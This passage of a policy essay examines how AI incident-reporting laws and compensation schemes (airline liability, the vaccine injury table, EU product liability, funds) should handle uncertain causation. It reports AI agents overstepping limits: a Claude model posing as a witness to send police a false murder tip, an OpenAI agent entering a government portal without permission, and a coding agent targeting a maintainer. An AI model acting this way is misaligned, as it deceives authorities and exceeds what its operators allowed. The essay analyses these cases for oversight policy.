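The gap between the first application and the other nineteen raises the question of whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved. The answer affects reporting deadlines as well as statistical totals. If the twenty applications are a single incident, a company might argue that the reporting period starts only when it understands the whole series. Making the first known application reportable would prevent that. If Anthropic had noticed the one in May, a prompt report might also have led someone to stop the rest, but without a public detection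 date, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had that chance.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it posed as a possible witness and submitted a tip. The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

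Whether this was a control incident depends on what Anthropic had told the model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company had barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data or sending anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The better view is that a general instruction to perform tasks doesn't direct a model to lie to the police, and that an implicit limit prohibited it. One could still argue that the model was doing as instructed, since it had found a page with a form and made up a task to go with it. Anthropic's label, "unintended", applies on either view, because a model can follow its instructions and still do something that nobody wanted.

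A company that gives looser instructions can more easily argue that its agent did nothing uninstructed. The guidance recommends instructions that clearly identify the scope of a task, but a company that follows this advice may have more incidents to report. A drafter could reduce this effect by listing a few acts that must be reported if they occur in testing, regardless of the agent's instructions, such as contacting the police or filing something with a real government office. The list would go out of date, but nobody would have to interpret a prompt to apply it.

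The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report. Hoefer's dates suggest that the company took most of that time to notice the tip. It told the police within a couple of weeks of noticing, at most. The police fairly objected to the delay in detection as well as the delay in reporting, but a reporting deadline would have addressed only the delay in reporting.

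**The Medicare portal.** Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates of the breach from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the prime minister dated the access to 18 June, which was still the date in California. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information.

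The case is clearly a control incident, because the AI was asked to research spending, not to break into a government system. It would be hard to fit into a harm-based definition, since no patient was hurt, the portal held statistics, and the agency's main loss was the time its staff spent investigating.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. By then the company knew that its agent had entered the portal, even if it did not know exactly why. If a conduct rule had applied from that date, the notice would have been due as follows:

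- With a 72-hour deadline, as in New York and Illinois, by 15 August.
- With a 15-day deadline, as in California, by 27 August.

OpenAI sent its email on 10 September, 29 days after the internal record. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. A trigger based on conduct would have required the company to share the preliminary findings that it admits it should have shared sooner. Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company would move to immediate incident reporting.

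However, the larger delay came before 12 August. Of the 83 days between the access and the email, 54 had passed by the time OpenAI documented what had happened, after a review that covered billions of runs. In Philadelphia, too, most of the delay came before detection. Every deadline discussed so far starts when a company discovers or becomes aware of something, so a company that rarely reviews its logs can comply and still report months late. A rule could require developers to review agents' actions within a set time after each run, at least when the agents have access to the live internet. That would take more work than filling in a form, but it would also make it easier to find out why an agent acted as it did, because the logs would be recent and the same version of the model would still be available for reruns.

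The notice was also slow to reach the right officials after OpenAI sent it. The email went to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinator did not hear of it for nine days. SB 53 at least names an office to receive reports.

### Misaligned behaviour as a trigger

Australia may now write its own conduct-based definition. On 10 November 2026 the government released 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident and accepted all of them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendation to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting that includes "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". The recommendation doesn't yet commit the government to requiring reports, despite the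 article's title. Legislation on AI safety may follow in 2027.

"Misaligned behaviour" would need a careful definition. A misaligned model ordinarily means one that pursues something other than what its developers or users intended, so the term describes why a model acted as well as what it did. A developer could accept that its agent had entered a government portal but deny that the agent was misaligned, arguing that it was looking for the data it had been asked to find and had misunderstood what it was allowed to do. Researchers could debate that for months. The term "agentic cyber incidents" would probably work better because it doesn't depend on the agent's reasons, and OpenAI knew by 12 August that its agent had entered the portal without permission.

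## Paying compensation before the cause is settled

A mistaken payment is harder for a company to undo than an unnecessary report, and the public may take the payment as proof that the company's product killed someone. But delay hurts the dead person's family, who may have lost an income and have rent due long before the engineers finish their investigation.

A compensation scheme uses cause to decide who should receive money and who should provide it. With a common fund, lawmakers no longer need cause to decide who provides the money, but it is much harder to decide who should receive it without considering cause. If a hospital had to compensate the family of everyone who died after its triage tool had rated them, whatever they died of, it would in effect be providing life insurance to emergency patients. A country might reasonably want that, but it would then be odd to exclude patients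 whom a nurse had assessed without software.

Lawmakers who want to make compensation easier to get tend to postpone part of the inquiry into the cause, or to presume a cause and let the other side disprove it.

### Two tiers of airline liability

An injured airline passenger has to prove that an accident caused the injury, and the Montreal Convention does not relax that requirement. It relaxes the proof of fault. The treaty's text, which the UK Government's *Carriage by Air Acts (Implementation of the Montreal Convention 1999) Order 2002* (2002) reproduces, divides a claim at a fixed amount:

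- Up to the limit, the airline has to pay even if it did nothing wrong.
- Above the limit, the airline has to pay unless it proves that the damage was not due to its own negligence or other wrongful conduct, or was due solely to a third party's.

The limit was originally 100,000 special drawing rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, raised it from 128,821 to 151,880 SDR, effective 28 December 2024, in *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024). The new limit was worth about $202,500 in October 2024, according to ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024).

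Suppose a passenger proves losses of 400,000 SDR. The airline owes the first 151,880 however careful it was, and the other 248,120 unless it can prove it was not to blame. In an ordinary negligence claim, the passenger would have to prove carelessness, and might get nothing if nobody could explain the accident. Under the Convention, that uncertainty hurts the airline instead, because it will struggle to prove that its crew and mechanics were not at fault if it doesn't know why its aircraft crashed.

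The airline has one defence in both tiers, which is to prove that the passenger's own negligence contributed to the injury. It then owes proportionately less, so a passenger who loses 100,000 SDR and is a quarter to blame gets 75,000 SDR. In return for the easier proof, passengers give up punitive damages, which the Convention rules out.

Families may need money before anyone has settled even the first tier. After an aircraft accident that kills or injures passengers, the airline must make advance payments to meet their immediate economic needs, but only if its national law requires it. These payments are not an admission of liability, and the airline can deduct them from any damages it pays later. The article leaves open whether a family must return the money if the airline is later found to owe nothing. A law on AI harm should settle this in advance, because families may be afraid to spend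 money they might have to return.

A triage law on this model would first have to specify who compensates the family. A passenger can claim from one airline, which can pursue other companies afterwards, but the patient's family faces both a hospital and a vendor. The hospital seems the better choice because the family knows who it is, and the hospital has the records on day 1 and can try to recover the money from the vendor later.

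The hospital could then make an advance payment within days of the death. To get more, the family would have to show that an accident occurred, and the blank oxygen field that staff noticed by day 15 would probably qualify. They would also have to prove that it led to the death. They could do so on the invented figures used earlier, because the patient had about a 60% chance of living if the tool had given a high rating. The hospital would owe full compensation up to the limit, regardless of who left the field blank. To avoid paying more than the limit, it would have to prove either that it was not negligent in letting staff skip the field or that the vendor was solely to blame.

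### The vaccine injury table

In the United States, people who believe a routine vaccine injured them claim against the federal government. Congress set up the programme that handles these claims in 1986 because it feared lawsuits against vaccine makers would cause shortages. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains that a tax of $0.75 on each dose pays for the awards, and that court officers called special masters decide the claims. Claimants do not have to prove anyone was at fault, but they do have to establish cause, which they can do in two ways.

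The easier way is to have an injury on an official list. eCFR's *Vaccine injury table*, the current text of the regulation, lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which the first symptoms must appear. For the seasonal flu vaccine, the list includes Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, if symptoms start 3 to 42 days after vaccination. The law therefore presumes that the vaccine caused the illness if symptoms start on day 20, but the claimant has to prove it if they start on day 50.

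An illness of unknown cause still counts under the table if it fits the definition and the time period. The government can defeat the presumption only by proving that something unrelated to the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury.

Some definitions also require the claimant to rule out other causes. A shoulder injury qualifies only if the pain starts within 48 hours and no other condition would explain the symptoms. A claimant with an old rotator cuff injury may therefore still have to argue about cause.

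Everyone else has to prove that the vaccine was a but-for cause. Under *Althen*, a 2005 decision of the federal appeals court that reviews these cases, a claimant can do so by providing:

- a medical theory that connects the vaccine with the injury;
- a logical sequence of cause and effect, showing that the vaccine was the reason for this injury;
- a suitable interval between the two.

These factors require much less than scientific certainty, but they still require an explanation. For the triage death, the family could offer a theory early on: a low rating delays treatment, and untreated clots kill. The interval is also short. The second factor would be difficult to show, because the nurse cannot say whether the decision would have been different without the tool.

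### Paying without deciding

Officials often pay without settling the cause at all. HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026), from the agency that administers the programme, breaks down the 11,050 successful petitions among those filed from 2006 to 2024:

| How the petition succeeded | Petitions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The government settled, without accepting that the vaccine was the cause | 6,506 | 59% |
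| The government conceded that the claimant was entitled to payment | 4,010 | 36% |
| A special master or judge decided the case | 534 | 5% |

The pattern has continued. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, counts 1,452 compensated cases between June 2024 and November 2025. The government had not conceded 860 of these, and it settled 691 of those 860.

A settlement spares both sides the risk and expense of a trial, but it also makes a payment poor evidence of harm. HRSA warns readers not to treat a payment as a finding that a vaccine injured someone. An AI scheme would need the same warning, and people would probably ignore it, as they have ignored warnings about unverified reports of vaccine deaths.

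By August 2026 the programme had found 13,310 petitions compensable and dismissed 13,360, and had paid out about $5.6 billion, including lawyers' fees. In the 2025 fiscal year it paid claimants $142.9 million in 1,037 awards, an average of about $138,000. It pays a fixed $250,000 for a death. Since 2006 it has made about two awards for every million vaccine doses distributed.

However, HRSA says a petition takes two to three years on average. The presumption shortens the argument over cause, but the law allows only eight special masters, and more than 3,400 petitions were waiting in September 2025.

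A second federal programme, for vaccines used in declared emergencies, gives some idea of what happens without an injury table. It has no table for COVID-19 vaccines, so officials consider each claim individually. According to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, the programme had decided 6,827 COVID-19 vaccine claims by March 2026 and found 95 eligible, or 1.4%. The older programme found 77% of petitions compensable in the ten years to 2025. The missing table can't account for the whole gap, because the emergency programme also has a stricter standard of proof, no judges and no payment for lawyers, and a pandemic vaccine given to most of the population was bound to attract many weak claims.

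### Who controls the list

HRSA says conditions go on the Vaccine Injury Table "for both scientific and policy reasons". The health secretary can change the table after consulting an expert commission and the public. The government added shoulder injuries in 2017, issued a rule to remove them in January 2021, and then withdrew the rule.

The list had not changed by October 2026, when a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, counted 14 injuries across 16 vaccine types. But the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wants the programme to cover autism, and people linked to him want to add as many as 300 conditions, KFF reports. Scholars reply in George Washington University's *Public Health Law and Policy Experts Urge Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr* (2026) that the evidence comes nowhere near justifying a petition to add hundreds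 of injuries. Separately, a July 2026 bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act* (2026), would let people who received COVID-19 vaccines use the older programme.

The programme has already examined the claim about autism. After special proceedings found no causal link, it dismissed more than 4,300 petitions in 2011 and 2012, most of them about autism. If the secretary now added autism to the table, the law would presume the link that those proceedings rejected.

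The cost could be enormous for any common condition. Suppose the table listed one that 1% of American children develop anyway. With about 3.6 million births a year, that is 36,000 new claims annually, and at the 2025 average award they would cost

36,000 × $138,000 ≈ $5.0 billion a year.

The trust fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025. Presuming that the product caused an injury is affordable only if the injury is rare without the product. A time window for reporting also works well under that condition.

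A table for AI could meet that condition by being narrow. One entry might cover deaths from a blood clot in the lungs within 24 hours of a low triage rating. The family would qualify by day 15, when the post-mortem found the clot, without the engineers' report. The vendor or fund could still try to prove that the patient would probably have died even with a high rating. That defence would fail on the original figures, which put the patient's chance of living with a high rating at 60%. It would succeed if prompt treatment saved only half of such patients, because this patient's chance would then be 43%.

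Somebody would have to keep the table up to date. Vaccines change slowly enough for researchers to study one injury for years, but a vendor may replace an AI model within months. Entries would therefore have to describe types of failure, such as missed clots, rather than particular models.

### Presumptions in EU product law

The EU leaves the claim in the ordinary courts but changes what the claimant has to prove. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, and it expressly counts software as a product. Member states must turn it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies only to products that reach the market or enter service from that date, so the old law will govern many AI tools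 already in use.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", courts must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. A triage tool arguably exists to prevent harm from delay, which would help the family's claim.

The starting point is still that the claimant proves the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 then sets out when a court must presume one or more of these:

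| What the court presumes | What has to be true | The triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The defendant fails to disclose evidence that it has to disclose | Applies if the vendor withholds the tool's logs |
| Defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Depends on which rules cover the tool |
| Defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal or foreseeable use | Doubtful, because a wrong rating looks like any other |
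| Causal link | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Strong by day 200 |
| Defect, causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect or link is likely | Useful if the engineers cannot explain the rating |

The rule in the third row presumes a defect only once the claimant has shown that the malfunction caused the damage. That works for an exploding bottle, where the cause of the damage is plain and only the flaw is hidden. In the triage case, everyone knows about the flaw by day 200, and the dispute is over whether it caused the damage.

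The fourth row fits that dispute well. Once the family has shown that treating a blank as a normal reading is a defect, the court would presume that the defect caused the death, because death from delayed treatment is what one would expect from such a defect. The vendor could rebut this presumption, like every other in the article, but it would have to produce the evidence. It could not reduce its liability by blaming the nurse, who is a third party. Only the fault of the patient, or of someone for whom the patient was responsible, can reduce it.

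The last row is the most important for AI and the least clear. The claimant must face "excessive difficulties", in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and must show that a defect or causal link is "likely". If "likely" means more likely than not, the rule would help claimants little in countries where they already have to prove only that much. It would help them a lot in Germany, where a judge normally has to be fully convinced of a fact. The same AI failure could therefore still lead to different results in different member states.

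A family with enough facts to make its claim plausible can also use the court to get relevant evidence from the defendant, within limits that protect trade secrets. A low rating followed by a post-mortem that found a clot should be enough. The reasoning, quoted in National Law Review, is that manufacturers "are better informed than the injured person".

Article 10 builds on earlier rulings of the EU's highest court. Mondaq's *Defective by design* summarises two of them. In a 2017 case about a vaccine, the court allowed national judges to infer both defect and cause from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus. In a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, it held that a device could count as defective because it belonged to a group with an abnormally high failure rate, without proof that the device itself was faulty.

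The pacemaker ruling might help the families of patients over 80 whom a tool rates slightly too low. These families could not identify an unusual event, as the air law test requires, but they might establish a defect from the tool's overall record. The presumption of cause could then cover deaths the tool did not cause, since many of those patients would have died anyway. The vendor would have to show this for each patient, and often could not.

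### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which covered negligence rather than defective products. If a claimant showed that a defendant was at fault, courts would have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault had influenced what the AI system produced or failed to produce. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it concluded that lawmakers were unlikely to agree on it.

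That would have helped with only part of the triage case. If the hospital had carelessly let staff skip the oxygen field, the court could have presumed that this led to the low rating, but the family would still have had to prove that the rating led to the death.

The withdrawal matters more for harms outside the Product Liability Directive, which covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data. If a biased model wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person has suffered none of these and has to rely on national law without the new presumptions.

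### A fund or compulsory insurance for AI harm

Presumptions don't help a family if the vendor has gone bankrupt. In a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance, with a fund to cover harm that no policy paid for. The new directive doesn't require such a fund, but it allows member states to use national compensation schemes for particular sectors when nobody is liable, or when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. Preferably, these schemes should not use public money.

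One objection is that a fund weakens deterrence. Suppose two vendors each sell a million triage ratings a year, and a fund pays $250,000 for each death that qualifies. Vendor A's tool leads to 4 such deaths and vendor B's to 16:

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to families | $1 million | $4 million |
| Flat levy per rating | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Levy based on each vendor's own record | $1 | $4 |

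Under a flat levy, the safer vendor subsidises the more dangerous one. If B improved its tool until it matched A's, payments would fall by $3 million, but B would keep only half the saving. With a hundred vendors of equal size, it would keep a hundredth. The vaccine tax has this weakness because it is the same for every dose, and the United States relies on regulators to keep vaccines safe.

The usual reply is to base the levy or insurance premium on each vendor's record, and to let the fund recover money from a vendor that was negligent. This is a good reply where there are enough cases, but it would work less well for a new product with no record, or for a failure so rare and severe that the first case would bankrupt the vendor.

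Critics also worry about paying the wrong people. Suppose 100 families each lost a relative after a tool gave the patient too low a rating, and each patient would have had a 60% chance of surviving with a correct one. A fund that presumed the tool caused the deaths would pay all 100 families, although about 40 of the patients would have died anyway. But a court that asked whether the tool was *probably* to blame would also award compensation to all 100, because each family could show a 60% chance that a correct rating would have saved the patient. If the chance were 43%, the court would award nothing to anyone, including the 43 or so families whose relatives would have lived with a correct rating. A fund could instead pay each family 43% of the full amount. Every family would then get too much or too little, but the total would be about right.

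That defence fails when the product's contribution is tiny or unknown. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a billion users, about 90,000 users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A fund that presumed the chatbot was responsible and paid $250,000 for each death would owe $22.5 billion a year. For harms like these, claimants should have to show more than use of the product, such as conversations in which the chatbot encouraged the person to die.

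Policymakers must also decide who should pay. They could tax each dose of a vaccine or each rating from a triage tool, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent unit, because one user may ask it for a recipe and another for a diagnosis. A levy on revenue would be simple, but it would charge for recipes and diagnoses at the same rate and collect nothing from free models. Charging the businesses that use AI in dangerous settings seems fairer. A hospital knows that it is using the model for triage, and it can pass some of the cost on to the vendor through its contract.

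Insurers could set those charges without explaining any single death. They would need to know how often patients die after a low rating and how often similar patients die elsewhere. They would also have to plan for a single flaw that harms patients in every hospital using the same tool, leading to hundreds of claims at once. Private insurers may refuse to cover that risk. The government would then have to cover the largest losses or accept that some families will get nothing.

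## Too many reports or too few

Insurers can price AI harm only from records of past incidents, and the wording of a reporting law determines which incidents are recorded. A broad definition produces many reports of events that turn out not to matter, and a narrow one misses some that did. While the cause of an event is unknown, no wording avoids both errors. Lawmakers have to decide how many needless reports they will accept to avoid missing one important incident.

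### When a report is worth making

Let *p* be the chance that an event matters, meaning that officials could use a report of it to prevent further harm. Let *b* be the loss if nobody reports an event that matters, and *c* the cost of reporting one that doesn't. On average, staying silent costs p × b and reporting costs (1 − p) × c. A report is therefore worth making when

p × b > (1 − p) × c,

which rearranges to

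p > c / (b + c).

Suppose a needless report costs $1,000 in staff time and missing an important one costs $1 million. Reporting is then worthwhile if the chance that the report is important exceeds 1,000 / 1,001,000, or about 0.1%. On day 1 after the triage death, the hospital can't say that the tool probably caused it, but it can hardly put the chance of a useful lesson below 0.1%.

The same rule explains why investigations and payments need more evidence than reports. If a fruitless investigation costs $200,000, the threshold rises to 200,000 / 1,200,000, or about 17%. With a payment, wrongly paying a claim is about as bad as wrongly refusing it, so b and c are equal and the threshold is 50%, roughly the "more likely than not" standard that many civil courts use. A reporting law that requires a probable cause holds reports to the standard of evidence for payments.

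### When nobody can read all the reports

The rule applies to one event at a time, but officials have to deal with all the reports together. In the following invented example, 100 of 10,000 events matter, and the officials have time to read 300 reports properly.

| | Wide definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of events that matter | 95 | 50 |
| Needless reports | 990 | about 50 |
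| Share of reports that matter | 95 / 1,085 ≈ 9% | 50 / 100 = 50% |
| Important events that officials find | 300 × 0.0876 ≈ 26 | 50 |

The wide definition brings in 45 more important events and 940 more needless reports, or about 21 needless reports for each additional important event. That is well worth it if missing an important event is a thousand times as bad as receiving a needless report. But if the officials read 300 reports picked at random, they will find only about 26 of the important events, roughly half as many as with the narrow definition. They would have to read about 570 reports to find as many.

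They could do much better by sorting the reports first. Suppose a quick check of a standard form lets them set aside 80% of the needless reports while keeping 90% of the important ones. That leaves 198 needless reports and about 86 important ones, few enough to read in full. A wide definition can therefore work well if the first report is short and easy to sort.

A company's interests also differ from society's when it decides whether to report. It pays for the paperwork, but other people suffer much of the harm if nobody learns from the event. A report on an important event may also help someone sue the company, so the company has the most to lose from reporting when the report would be most useful to everyone else. According to an editor's note from the AI Incident Database, the organisations best able to understand AI failures are also the most reluctant to document them. If a law required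 companies to estimate p, their estimates would be low. The law should instead list facts that a company can recognise.

### What vague wording and exemptions have done elsewhere

Wei and Heim give an example from car safety. When NHTSA's rules were unclear about which defect documents manufacturers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same problems NHTSA had identified.

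Exemptions can do as much damage as vague wording. Some US states exempted stolen data from breach notification if it was encrypted, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the encryption key had been stolen too. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole, according to research by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite. The fall may also have had other causes, but the companies' behaviour is a warning about exclusions for user error or prompt injection, because a company that can find an exemption has a reason to stop investigating.

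A law that covers only serious harm leaves out most of the incidents a regulator could learn from. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, healthcare has up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. If that ratio held for AI, a regulator with 100 harmful incidents a year could also face 30,000 near misses, so it would need a very good way to sort reports if the law required every near miss to be reported.

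### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested whether a set of criteria would pick out real AI incidents. Their framework decides whether an incident needs an international response, which is a more demanding question than whether a company should report it. An assessor works through eight criteria:

1. **AI causation:** Was AI a causal factor? The assessor can attach a level of confidence to the answer.
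2. **Scope:** Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. **Immediate escalation:** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. **Pattern:** Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that they should count together?
5. **Harm:** Does the harm fall into a recognised category, and is it at least Level 4 on a five-level scale?
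6. **Spread:** Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
7. **Irreversibility:** Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss:** Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

The result is "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer support) or "discard". For each incident, the team asked which criterion would have triggered a response and what evidence was available at the time. They then changed some of the facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

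| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Grok users made sexualised images of people without consent, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database on Moltbook, an agent platform, and obtained 1.5 million authentication tokens | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm, with no single triggering event | Escalate |
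| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin; nobody confirmed that AI was involved | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
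| A linked network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

The framework worked best for severe incidents with a clear beginning and an identifiable role for AI, and less well for the Grok images and the psychological harm. The team found the but-for question "unanswerable" for a single image or conversation. Criterion 4 solved this by combining many small events into one large incident.

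The scoring of these two incidents is less convincing. According to the paper, both escalated because of the severity of their combined harm, although neither reached Level 4 in any single category. Both scored Level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to add those scores. The escalations therefore seem to depend on the assessors' judgement that the harm was worse than the scale showed.

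Criterion 4 also requires a shared root cause, which investigators may not know until late in an investigation. The idea comes from an EU law on the digital resilience of financial firms, which makes firms combine incidents with the same root cause. For AI, grouping events that involve the same system and the same kind of outcome, then looking for a root cause, would be easier.

The ricin case shows the risk of putting causation first. AI involvement was unconfirmed and the suspect already knew some toxicology, so the case did not qualify under the framework. That may be right for an international response. But if a reporting law also required a finding of cause first, a company that suspected its chatbot had helped with a poison plot would have no duty to tell anyone until somebody confirmed it. The paper defends this criterion by saying that every framework it compared requires such a finding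 first. This is doubtful for aviation, which the paper cites elsewhere as a model, because states must investigate a missing airliner before anyone knows why it disappeared.

The team also considered a criterion about whether someone acted intentionally, but left it out partly because assessors can rarely determine this at the start. They can rarely determine causation at the start either, which is a good reason to leave it out too.

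In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado's strongest argument against harm-based triggers is that a developer that discovers the theft of its model's weights is unlikely to see the harm that follows, while the people harmed may not know the model was involved. Neither can establish the causal link alone, so a law that requires that link for a report may get no report from either.

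The team chose the ten incidents for the test and applied its own criteria to them, so other assessors might have reached different results. Nearly all of the ten were serious or widely reported, so the test can show what a definition misses but not how many trivial events it would include.

### What industry and researchers want

The companies that would have to file many of the reports want their duties closely defined. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends mandatory reports tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm, with voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings. It argues that overly broad definitions would make it hard for officials to find the reports they should act on, and that vague ones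 would lead companies to report different things.

The invented figures support the first of these warnings, and NHTSA's experience supports the second. But both are better arguments for precise definitions than for narrow ones. "A death within 24 hours of a low triage rating" is precise, yet it includes deaths that nobody can explain. SB 53 uses "loss of control" in a narrow provision, but the term is still vague.

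The Forum also asks for deadlines that don't assume a company has already found the root cause. A law could do this by allowing more time or by requiring less in the first report. Requiring less seems better because officials would hear about the event sooner.

Voluntary reporting has a mixed record. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs the system and removes reporters' names, and the aviation regulator mostly can't use the reports to punish anyone. American railways copied this system, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation system would transfer easily to AI, where companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. They see a use for both mandatory reports of severe harm, which companies can amend later, and voluntary systems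 that collect what those reports leave out.

GovAI would go further and make near-miss reports mandatory, including those from training, testing and internal use. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. GovAI also notes that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, even though several jurisdictions already required reports. These cases are good evidence that current laws miss too much, but they don't show how many reports would be filed if near misses had to be reported.

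*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes extending Article 73 of the EU AI Act to all types of incident, and suggests protecting companies from liability if they disclose near misses.

Several proposals try to cover a broad range of incidents while keeping the workload manageable. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), which summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries, recommends a broad definition of an incident, with mandatory reporting of severe cases and voluntary reporting of near misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests matching the amount of paperwork to the severity of the incident. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law can cover more events if each report requires little work, and that it should require more demanding disclosures only for narrow categories of events. Industry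 could accept much of this. The main dispute is over whether reporting near misses should be mandatory.

### Reports as evidence in lawsuits

Even when a report is quick to file, a company may keep quiet for fear of legal consequences. Hoefer points out that a candid report can show what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The fear affects individuals too. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. People don't always act as they say they would in surveys, but 72% is a large share. Wei and Heim also warn that companies afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, which would hurt both investigators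 and victims.

Lawmakers can reduce this fear in several ways. One is a rule that a report is not an admission, like the US rule for medical devices, but lawyers can still use the report to find witnesses and documents. A stronger law could keep the report out of court. GovAI recommends testing "safe harbors", legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. Those limits alone would not stop a bereaved family from suing.

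Too much protection would also be unfair to that family. In the triage case, their claim depends on the blank oxygen field, and a hospital shouldn't be able to hide the tool's log by attaching it to a protected report. A reasonable compromise would protect the report and any opinions in it, but not the underlying records. The company would also need to face a penalty for failing to report, or it might still be better off staying silent.

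An early notice that doesn't discuss cause needs less legal protection than a full report. If a company reports that a patient died six hours after a low rating, the family's lawyer learns little that the family couldn't find out anyway. The later analysis of what went wrong carries more legal risk. The early notice does establish when the company knew of the death, which would help later victims if the company did nothing, but a company that knowingly ignores a possible danger has a weak claim to protection.

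### A definition in three stages

These arguments support a definition that asks for more as people learn more. The deadlines below are only suggestions.

| Stage | Trigger | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short notice | A listed outcome has a listed connection with an AI system, or an agent takes a significant action outside its operator's limits | 3 days after the company or operator learns these facts | What happened, when, and which system and version; "unknown" is an acceptable answer to anything else |
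| Fuller report | The known facts would lead a reasonable person to suspect that the AI system contributed | 15 days after those facts are known | The sequence of events, the relevant logs and any suspected contributing factors |
| Finding of cause | None, because the investigation is already under way | At the end of the investigation, with regular updates before then | The but-for cause and root cause, or a statement that nobody could establish them |

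The "listed connection" is a set of facts that links a system to an outcome without asserting that the system caused it. For a triage tool, it could be a patient's death within 24 hours of a low-urgency rating. Regulators would have to write a different connection for each kind of system, because a time window works only where the outcome is rare without the system. A missed diagnosis would count as contributing to the outcome, even though the patient already had the disease.

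Once it filed the notice, a company would also have to preserve logs and the version of the system involved. Officials could ask for the fuller report early if a notice worried them, so the company could not delay it indefinitely by claiming to suspect nothing. Neither the notice nor the fuller report would determine who pays.

The EU's Article 73 already accepts an incomplete first report, and Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice, with a fuller report later, where rapid reporting would interfere with a company's efforts to contain the incident. In the staged reporting considered here, by contrast, the first report would not require anyone to suspect a causal link.

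### Five cases

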